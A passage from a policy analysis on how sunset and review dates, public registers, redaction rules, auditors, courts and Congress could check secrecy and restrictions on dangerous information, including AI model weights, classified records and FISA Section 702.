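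The EU AI Act's computing threshold is a good test of this kind of review, because a fixed number goes out of date. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) notes that the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also take on extra testing and security duties, but it can still release the model.

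Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already used twice the threshold amount of computing power by 2023. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, but Article 112 sets no separate date for reconsidering it. The general report of 2029 would be a natural time to do so, more than six years after GPT-4 came out. That report is nearly three years away, so we can't yet judge whether reviews under Article 112 ever loosen any restrictions.

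### When American secrets expire

Executive Order 13526 also limits how long information can stay classified. An official who classifies something must choose a date or event for its release. If no earlier date or event is suitable, the limit is normally ten years, though the official can extend it to as many as 25. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified when they are 25 years old, whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

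Agencies can keep some records secret past 25 years on nine grounds, such as protecting a human source or withholding information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Most exempted records face another limit at 50 years, and some can stay secret for 75 years or longer. The exemptions allow for information that stays dangerous, but they also let a cautious agency avoid the sunset date. A count of records that passed the 25-year mark would therefore overstate how much became public.

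A record can also lose its classification without becoming available to readers. In a memorandum issued with the order, Obama acknowledged a backlog of more than 400 million pages already subject to automatic declassification and told the National Archives to deal with it by the end of 2013. Part of the delay came from records containing several agencies' information, because each agency could ask to review its own part. If four agencies each clear 90% of the records they see, and their objections are unrelated, all four will clear only 66% of the records (0.9⁴). Agencies can cause delay even when they follow the rules. The National Archives reported that all 16 declassification programmes it inspected in one year had passed.

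A more recent case shows that a disclosure deadline can pass without effect when secrecy ends only if officials act. On 17 March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, ruled on how the FBI searches intercepted messages. By law, officials had 180 days to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions, but nothing would become public automatically if they did neither. In July the acting attorney general told senators that he expected to meet the deadline. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the deadline passed on 13 September with nothing released, and that the ruling was still secret on 27 October.

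### Sunset dates on surveillance powers

American surveillance laws offer a long record of what legislators do when a sunset date arrives, although these laws give the government powers instead of restricting what it publishes. Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 of the act let investigators obtain "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or intelligence investigation, including business records. Another section let them wiretap people who change phones. Congress set both powers to expire at the end of 2005. It later added a third temporary power, to monitor suspected terrorists with no known link to a group.

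According to Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, Congress extended the expiry date of the three powers six times before June 2015, sometimes by only weeks or months. Congress used one early renewal to require more evidence before a court could order someone to hand over records, but the larger reform came after press reports in 2013 that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk under Section 215. The three powers lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored them the next day with new limits.

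They lapsed again on 15 March 2020 after lawmakers failed to agree on further reforms, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed them as expired four years later. Sunset dates can therefore end a power, though in this case it took more than 18 years and eight extensions. Even then, investigators could still use the old powers in investigations that had begun before the expiry.

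The 2015 reform suggests that a sunset works better when outsiders know what is being renewed. Before the press reported on the telephone programme, most of the public had no way to object to it. A sunset on the government's unpublished framework for testing AI models would have the same weakness.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a messier record. Since 2008 it has let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. Congress has renewed the law regularly, most recently in 2024, for two years.

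Supporters of that renewal pointed to 56 changes meant to prevent abuse, according to CyberScoop. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But the 2024 law largely wrote the FBI's existing rules into statute, so it may not explain most of the decline. The figures may also omit some searches, since the court reportedly found in March 2026 that analysts could use filters to reach Americans' messages without the required records.

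A deadline can also prevent reform. In 2024 an amendment to require warrants under FISA Section 702 failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. The Senate rejected a similar amendment by 42 to 50, hours before the law was due to expire. *With the Passage of RISAA, FISA 702 Reform Has Been Delayed*, a Center for Democracy and Technology article on EIN Presswire, argues that many senators voted no only to avoid a lapse. The centre supported the amendment, so it had a reason to read the vote that way, but its explanation is plausible because voting for a change is risky when the other chamber has no time to approve it.

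In April 2026 Congress extended Section 702 by 10 days and then by another 45 (The Washington Times, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected a further short extension by 198 to 218, and the law expired the next day. Congress had not concluded that the country no longer needed the surveillance; the immediate dispute was about who should run the intelligence agencies. Democrats refused to extend the law after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director (AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026).

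Collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court authorisations in force until they expire. The court had approved a one-year authorisation in March, so agencies can collect messages until 17 March 2027. In 2008, a court enforced a similar clause against Yahoo, which had refused to comply after an earlier law expired, according to the Brennan Center. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

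By 18 November Congress had not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) said that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the law if Congress waited. The transition clause prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also removed much of the pressure that was supposed to make Congress decide by June.

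### How routine renewal defeats a sunset

Whether a sunset limits the number of restrictions depends mostly on how often officials renew them. Suppose they restrict 200 new items a year for five years each, and renew a share r of the items whose terms run out. If every item has the same chance of renewal each time, it stays restricted for 5 ÷ (1 − r) years on average. By Little's law,

items held in the long run = 200 × 5 ÷ (1 − r) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − r).

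| Share renewed each time | Average years held | Items after 5 years | Items after 25 years | Items in the long run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 7 | 1,000 | 1,425 | 1,430 |
| 80% | 25 | 1,000 | 3,362 | 5,000 |
| 95% | 100 | 1,000 | 4,524 | 20,000 |
| 100% | No end | 1,000 | 5,000 | No limit |

If officials renew 95% of restrictions each time they expire, a restriction with a five-year term lasts a century on average. For the first 25 years, the total number of restrictions in force would be nearly the same as if officials never released anything. Patent secrecy orders are a more extreme case, since officials have recently renewed all but about one in 370 each year.

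Routine renewal shows up in the total very slowly. After five years every row holds 1,000 items, because no term has run out yet. In the sixth year, 200 items come up for renewal, and officials renew either 60 or 190 of them. An auditor who asks for the renewal rate could therefore see the problem decades before the total approaches 20,000.

Routine renewal also makes careful review harder by adding to the workload. In the long run, officials who renew 30% of expiring items make about 286 decisions a year, while those who renew 95% make 4,000. If the staff doesn't grow, each decision at the higher rate gets about one-fourteenth of the time, and a tired official who fears blame will probably renew.

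Renewal rates can be high even when officials review carefully. Suppose they judge every item correctly, and 60 of each year's 200 new items will stay dangerous for good. In the sixth year they renew 30%. By the 26th year, 440 items come up for renewal, because the dangerous ones from earlier years keep returning, and officials renew 300 of them, or 68%. The total also keeps growing by 60 a year instead of settling at 1,430. An auditor should therefore compare renewal rates for items of the same age and have fresh reviewers check a sample of the renewals.

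Officials are less likely to renew a restriction out of habit if renewing it takes more effort than releasing the item. An agency could require a new written reason for each renewal, forbid the person who imposed the restriction from renewing it, and require someone more senior to decide on a second renewal. These rules would also discourage some justified renewals, so they suit items whose release would do limited harm.

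### Calendar dates and triggering events

Anyone can tell when a sunset date has passed, even without knowing the secret, but an official has to choose the date before knowing how quickly the danger will fade. Restrictions can instead end when a stated event happens. The classification order allows either, but events can be unreliable. In 2012, the Energy Department replaced what the National Archives called "erratic declassification events" with fixed dates.

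An obvious trigger for lifting a restriction on an AI model is the release of a comparable open-weight model, but it is hard to decide what counts as comparable. Suppose a withheld model and an open one each complete 70 of 100 cybersecurity tasks, but only the withheld model can break into the control systems of power stations. A trigger based on the total score would lift the restriction too early. The same could happen if the open model's developer had trained it on the test questions. The restriction could just as easily last too long, because the holder may never run the comparison, or may always find some respect in which its own model is better. Naming the relevant tasks in advance, and having someone other than the holder run the tests every few months, would reduce both problems.

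Completion of a software repair is a natural trigger for publishing a vulnerability, but "completed" can mean several things. If it means that the manufacturer has issued a patch, publication may come too early. For example, if a flaw affects 10 million devices and owners patch 85% of them within six months, publishing the method then would expose the other 1.5 million. If "completed" means that every device is safe, publication may never happen, because some owners never install updates and some manufacturers go out of business. The holder could publish once a set share of devices, such as 95%, has been patched, and set a final date in case nobody can measure the share. Holders of the cryptography findings of December 2026 face the same choice and could tie publication of the methods to progress with the upgrade.

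Changes in measured capability are a better guide to when to tighten restrictions than to when to loosen them. Pistillo and Stix propose dividing the path towards a dangerous capability into zones. AI safety institutes would protect information more strictly as a model approached a "red line", and could classify it if necessary. A rising test score is a clear reason to move a model to a stricter zone. But danger can fall while the model's capabilities, and therefore its score, stay the same, for example because hospitals have improved their defences or a rival has published the same method. If only the score can change a model's zone, the restrictions will stay in place even after the danger has fallen.

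Scores can also fall for misleading reasons. A developer that wants to release a model might test it half-heartedly, or better prompts might later bring out abilities that the first testers missed. Safeguards can lower a score too. That may justify restoring access to a model on the developer's own servers, as happened with Fable 5, but not publishing its weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

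A holder could promise to reconsider a restriction as soon as a named event happens, and also let it expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The event would prompt a review if the danger changed early, and the date would force a decision if the event never came or nobody noticed it. For AI, the fixed date should usually be close. If open-weight models are between three months and a year behind closed ones, a five-year limit on access to a closed model could last four years longer than the reason for it.

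### Whether expiry could release something irreversible

Critics of sunset dates can point out that if an official misses a deadline, a restriction could expire on something that should never be published, such as a model that helps people make a pathogen. Barnett's argument about irreversible releases makes this worry more serious.

One reply is that when a rule against publishing expires, the government loses its power to forbid publication, but the holder of the material still decides whether to release it. If the order of 12 June against Anthropic had simply expired, the company could have sold Fable 5 abroad again, but the model's weights would have stayed on its own servers.

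This reply works fairly well for dangerous findings held by companies, which seldom gain much by publishing them. But expiry may change nothing, because a company can still choose to stay silent. The reply is weaker for government secrets. Once a record loses its classification, people can request it under freedom of information law, and an agency can no longer refuse just because it is classified. An employee who discloses it no longer risks punishment for revealing classified information. Declassification is partly meant to have these effects, but they make an accidental lapse more dangerous.

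When a restriction on publishing model weights ends, the effect depends on who holds the weights. A company that sells access to a closed model would probably keep them private anyway, but one that normally publishes its weights might be waiting for the rule to end and could post them online within hours. In that case, ending the rule would have almost the same effect as publishing the weights.

The risk also grows with the number of companies holding such models. Suppose ten companies have models of similar danger, and each has a 5% chance of publishing its weights in the year after a rule expires. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A single publication would make the other companies' caution much less useful.

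Congress let Section 702 expire during a dispute about an appointment, and it can still restore the law. If a ban on publishing dangerous model weights had expired on the same day for the same reason, a developer could have lawfully published such weights on 13 June. Restoring the ban in December would not have undone the release. A transition clause would have delayed this danger only until the clause itself expired.

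The reply therefore fails for sufficiently dangerous weights that their holders want to publish. For those weights, a review date is the safer default, even though the guidance reviews suggest that officials will release too little. The government could reduce that risk by reviewing the restriction every few months and giving the decision to someone who did not impose it. It could still attach sunset dates to limits on customers' access, because a developer can switch access off again if it proves dangerous. Rules requiring developers to guard weights against theft should not expire with either kind of restriction, since weights can be stolen even from a company that does not want to publish them.

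Alternatively, when a ban on publishing weights expires, a duty to give notice could replace it. A developer would have to tell the government 90 days before publishing, and the government could block publication only by issuing a new order based on fresh tests. Officials who had neglected the old restriction would get a second chance to act, but they would have to explain why this particular model was still dangerous. The notice period would have to be long enough for the tests, and letting the duty expire would bring back the original problem.

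## Outside checks on restrictions that cannot be published

A review date does little good if only the official who set it knows it. Outsiders can't read a secret finding, but they can learn that it exists, who is withholding it and when that person has promised to reconsider. Someone they trust can also read it for them, though what that reader finds will depend on what the reader is asked to look for.

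### What a public register can show

A register entry can list a code number for the item, its general type, the reason for withholding it, the person responsible and the next review date. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published most of this information about their cryptography findings, though they didn't call it a register. They didn't say who would reconsider the decision or when.

Totals can show that a developer is neglecting its reviews, even if the individual entries reveal almost nothing about the restricted items. Suppose a developer lists 50 restricted items, and 20 of them are due for review during the year. If the developer reviews only five of those 20, readers can see that it missed three-quarters of its deadlines for the year.

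But a detailed entry can reveal part of the secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists withheld some of their results before the atomic bomb project began. One withheld paper showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite an excellent material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and ignored graphite for the rest of the war. They relied on heavy water and never had enough of it for key experiments. An entry that read "neutron absorption in carbon" might have prompted them to repeat the measurement. "Nuclear physics, one paper, review in a year" would have revealed much less, though perhaps still more than the physicists wanted.

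When even a vague entry is too risky to publish, a holder can still make later changes to the record detectable by using a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file to identify it. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long file from its hash. Navaie wants researchers to publish hashes of the files they release so that later alterations show up, and the same technique would work for files they withhold. OpenAI and Anthropic could have lodged hashes of their findings with an outside party on the day of discovery. Once the dates no longer mattered to a rival, that party could have confirmed how quickly the companies told the government. A hash doesn't show whether a file is dangerous, so this method can check whether the holder is honest about the record but not whether secrecy is needed.

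### Redaction rules in California and New York

Two American states require AI developers to account for redactions in their safety documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer may redact only what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

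The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains almost the same clause. It amends the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The duty to justify redactions could help outsiders tell commercial secrecy from caution, because a developer that cites trade secrets has admitted that danger is not its reason. Outsiders usually can't tell the two apart when a company simply withholds its weights.

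The redaction clauses don't require anyone to read the full text. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an earlier version of the New York law went further. It would have required developers to show unredacted safety protocols to the state attorney general and the homeland security division, hire an independent auditor every year, and publish a summary of the audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final Act dropped the audit and the whistleblower protections.

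In California, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, for up to $1 million per violation. An unnecessary redaction arguably makes a document non-compliant, but the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect a passage that nobody outside the company has seen. That reason would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing staff who handle serious safety risks and have reasonable cause to report a violation to the attorney general.

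A developer can also avoid the redaction rule by leaving a finding out of the summaries that SB 53 requires, because it then has no redaction to justify. The omission would break the law only if it made the summary materially false or misleading. The rule also sets no date for reviewing redactions. A developer that redacts a passage in December 2026 could lawfully delete the original in December 2031 without ever reconsidering the redaction, and nobody could then check whether it was justified.

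Both states also exempt companies' incident reports, and their assessments of the risks of using models internally, from public-records law, with no end date. Each state will publish anonymised incident totals every year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but readers won't be able to tell from the totals how many reports could safely be public.

### Navaie's procedure for restricting research

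Navaie's procedure begins before the restriction takes effect. It offers four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Any choice short of full publication goes through these steps:

1. The researchers convene a committee that includes the head of the study, a safety reviewer with no connection to it and an outside expert in the field. A company can use its own safety team instead of the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary. It still needs a named outside reviewer when the research claims to reduce catastrophic risk. If the research will help justify deploying a model, the decision goes to a standing board that keeps minutes.
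2. The committee completes and signs a five-part form. It covers the threat, the likely harm, whether redaction or limited access would reduce it, the level of disclosure, and a date or condition for reconsidering. If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction.
3. The committee publishes a log entry with the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and its members' names.
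4. Anyone can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction has run past its review date.
5. A new committee reviews the case. At least half its members must have taken no part in the original decision.

The procedure therefore sets review dates, though not sunset dates, and publishes them. Outsiders can object when a date passes without a review, which should make routine neglect harder. It will be harder for them to object when the committee has set a condition, such as "when defences exist", because they may not be able to tell whether it has been met.

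Publishing the members' names could also discourage needless restrictions. Officials withhold too much because they are blamed more for harmful releases than for excessive caution, and named members could be blamed for a restriction that later looks foolish. The effect may be small, since a disaster after a release would still attract far more attention.

The second review is not fully independent. On a committee of three, only two members would have to be new, so the head of the study could sit on both committees and defend the first decision. Navaie doesn't specify who chooses the new members. A challenger also has to argue against a threat model without seeing the material, which favours the people who wrote it. Barring everyone involved in the first decision from voting would fix part of this, and little would be lost because they could still give evidence.

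Nobody has yet tested the procedure. Navaie tried out a different part of his code, a rubric for scoring research papers, on eight papers, and he calls the code a proposal whose effects still need validation. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent check of its central claim, which suggests that the code would require a large change in habits. He also designed the code for research that supports a safety claim. A company could apply it to findings that it never intends to mention, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

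### Reviewers who can see the secret

Some government reviewers already have the clearances to read secrets. Inspectors general and the Information Security Oversight Office can ask whether a record should be classified, but only for the government's own classification decisions. Agencies that test models under Executive Order 14409 can see unreleased models, but their task is to measure cyber capabilities. California's Office of Emergency Services will receive companies' summaries of internal risks, normally every three months, and must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. None of these reviewers is assigned to judge whether a company's unpublished finding could be published safely.

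An embedded evaluator works inside the company and sees research as it happens. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes placing full-time auditors in AI companies as part of a possible international ban on research towards superintelligence. It compares them to the inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An embedded evaluator could notice a finding that was never entered in the register, which a visitor with a list of documents would miss. But the auditors in Scher's proposal look for forbidden research, and they could expect to be blamed only for overlooking that, not for ignoring a harmless result that the company had restricted.

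The external auditors due to start work soonest are those planned under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. An internal team will make sure that the monitoring works, an external auditor will assess it independently, and a board committee will receive reports from both.

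CNA (2026) reported that at a meeting on 3 December, the six companies agreed with the White House to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditor's stated task is to "monitor model safety".

That task does not include checking for over-restriction. An Accord auditor might discover that a company has withheld 30 harmless findings and still report, correctly, that every control is working. The company also chooses its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest even if the auditor only checks the controls.

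| Reviewer | What they can see | What they check | Over-restriction covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general and the Information Security Oversight Office | Classified government records | Whether officials classified them properly | Yes, for government secrets only |
| Agencies testing models under Executive Order 14409 | Models that developers submit | Cyber capabilities | No |
| Resident auditors proposed by Scher | Research inside a company | Whether anyone is doing banned research | No |
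| Accord auditors | A company's safety controls | Whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | No |
| Navaie's second committee | Material behind a contested restriction | Whether the restriction is too broad or has run too long | Yes, if someone objects |

Adding reviewers who look only for danger could worsen the upward drift in restrictions, because they can object to a release but have no reason to object to a restriction. With little additional access to secrets, an Accord auditor could read a random sample of withheld findings and publish one sentence a year stating how many it read and how many of those the company could have released at least in part. Readers would learn how often the company withholds too much, and the board would have to explain that rate.

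The Accord also commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust problems. Shared standards could also make over-restriction harder to detect. If one company publishes a kind of test result that the others withhold, and no harm follows, outsiders have some evidence that the others are too cautious. Outsiders would lose that comparison if all six signatories adopted the same rule.

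### Verifying a ban on research

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to make governments more confident that a research ban is working, from search warrants and sting operations to reviewing papers before publication. Many involve monitoring people because the work can be hard to detect. Scher cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the algorithmic improvements in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

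Restrictions could spread to protect the verification system. Scher suggests that governments may also want to ban research that would undermine it, such as methods for training a model on computers scattered across many places. That would be reasonable if the original ban was justified, since a ban that people can easily evade achieves little. But officials might keep both bans without asking again whether the first is still necessary, and an inspector who checks only compliance would not notice.

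Some of the same tools could check whether restrictions are needed. Scher describes an AI system that would read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it broke a rule. A similar system could compare a company's internal test reports with its register and disclose only how many were missing. Both inspectors and the company would have to trust that the system was accurate and that nobody had tampered with it.

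He also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions sign statements that no banned research is under way. They could also sign a statement that the company holds no finding past its review date. Getting employees in five divisions to lie is harder than persuading one manager to sign a false statement, but employees who don't know about a finding could still sign one in good faith.

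### What a court could review

An American court can examine a government order that stops someone from publishing. Lawyers call such an order a prior restraint because it prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher expect different kinds of AI restriction to face different tests.

They think courts would treat classifying AI research done outside government as a classic prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. To defend the classification, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A rule requiring approval before a company releases a model would be an administrative prior restraint, which they expect courts to accept more readily if it has proper procedural safeguards. They also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Courts tend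 to give software less protection the more it works as a tool and the less it communicates ideas to people. The litigation over Bernstein's encryption program left the question unsettled, so this is a forecast of how judges will rule.

The test for classified research comes closer than most of the reviews described so far to auditing whether a restriction is needed. Suppose the government ordered OpenAI and Anthropic never to publish their methods for attacking cryptography. The companies' lawyers would quote the officials who said in December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The government could answer that the threat is small only because the methods are secret, and a judge could read the methods in private, with expert help, to decide whether that was true.

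No such case is likely, because the two companies are withholding the methods by choice. The First Amendment limits what the government can forbid, but it gives readers no general right to make a private company publish. Courts can therefore test restrictions that someone bound by them wants to challenge, but not most decisions by companies to withhold findings.

Mark and Scher favour both approval rules and classified research for dangerous AI. They cite the Atomic Energy Act, which made nuclear research secret, as a precedent. But they conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law first, because courts are unlikely to let agencies claim such broad powers under old laws.

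### Proposals in Congress

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write that law with limits on its use. It accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic's models in June may have been legitimate. But it wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for every such restriction, whatever legal authority the government relies on. In one of its hypothetical examples, a government secretly names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. Neither voters nor the excluded party could object, because they wouldn't know.

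The centre names two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It went to two House committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in September, and Crowell & Moring wrote in late October that Congress was still considering it.

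*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes how a developer could contest an emergency order against its model. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the responsible cabinet secretary would have to justify the order. It could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and appeal that court's ruling. Congress would receive every order and a report twice a year on how the government had used the power. A developer that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

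This procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, officials who cited such a risk would have had to use it for an order like the one against Anthropic. They might have avoided it by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export policy. The procedure also begins with an order, so a request like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 would probably not lead to a hearing or a report to Congress. The centre's phrase about any authority matters because of this gap.

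How long an order can last matters as much as who reviews it. The sponsors' summary uses the words "risk has passed", and someone has to decide when it has. A fixed expiry date would force officials to justify renewing the order even if the developer was too small, or too worried about retaliation, to ask for a hearing.

The bill might also weaken the state redaction rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical commentary, reports that it would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act on transparency, audits and incident reports. The commentary also criticizes the bill for leaving out the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft law, although the bill does create a confidential channel for reporting incidents. An employee could report an incident through that channel but would have less protection against being fired for it. If Congress replaces the state laws, it could at least keep the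 duties to explain redactions and preserve the full text, and give a named official the right to read that text.

A congressional override would seldom work. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has generally been able to cancel an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A rule that ended each order after 60 days unless Congress approved it would shift the burden of winning votes to the president. But Congress might then let a justified order lapse during an unrelated dispute, as it did with Section 702. Such a lapse would matter most for a ban on publishing weights.

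### The case for secrecy and speed

Officials who learn of a serious danger may have no time to consult a committee. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure could be too slow for AI, and that governments have often acted only after a disaster. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration was created after a mid-air collision in 1956. A fast order can be right even when the alarm is probably false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a flaw in a model's safeguards would let attackers do $100 million of damage a day, and that switching the model off costs $2 million a day. The expected damage is $10 million a day, so officials should switch the model off immediately.

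If a week of testing lowers the chance to 1%, the expected damage falls to $1 million a day, and the order then costs more than it saves. The need for speed therefore justifies postponing the review until after the order, but not skipping it. The testing is also more likely to happen if a hearing is already scheduled.

Secrecy is a stronger reason for an exception, because a public explanation can reveal the flaw to attackers. But officials can still explain an order privately to the developer and a judge. Anthropic says it got no such explanation in the June letter. The company already had the model, its weights and its usage logs, so a private description of the bypass would have added little risk, and it would have helped the company start on a repair sooner.

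Some restrictions are harder to check because even a judge or auditor is one more person who could leak the secret. If each person who knows it has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, adding three reviewers to a group of 100 raises the chance of a leak from about 63% to 64%, while adding them to a group of two raises it from 2% to 5%. The risk of a leak is therefore a weak objection to outside review when a whole research department knows about a finding, but a much stronger one when only two people have seen it. In that case, one reviewer reading the file where it is already kept may be the most outside checking that is safe.
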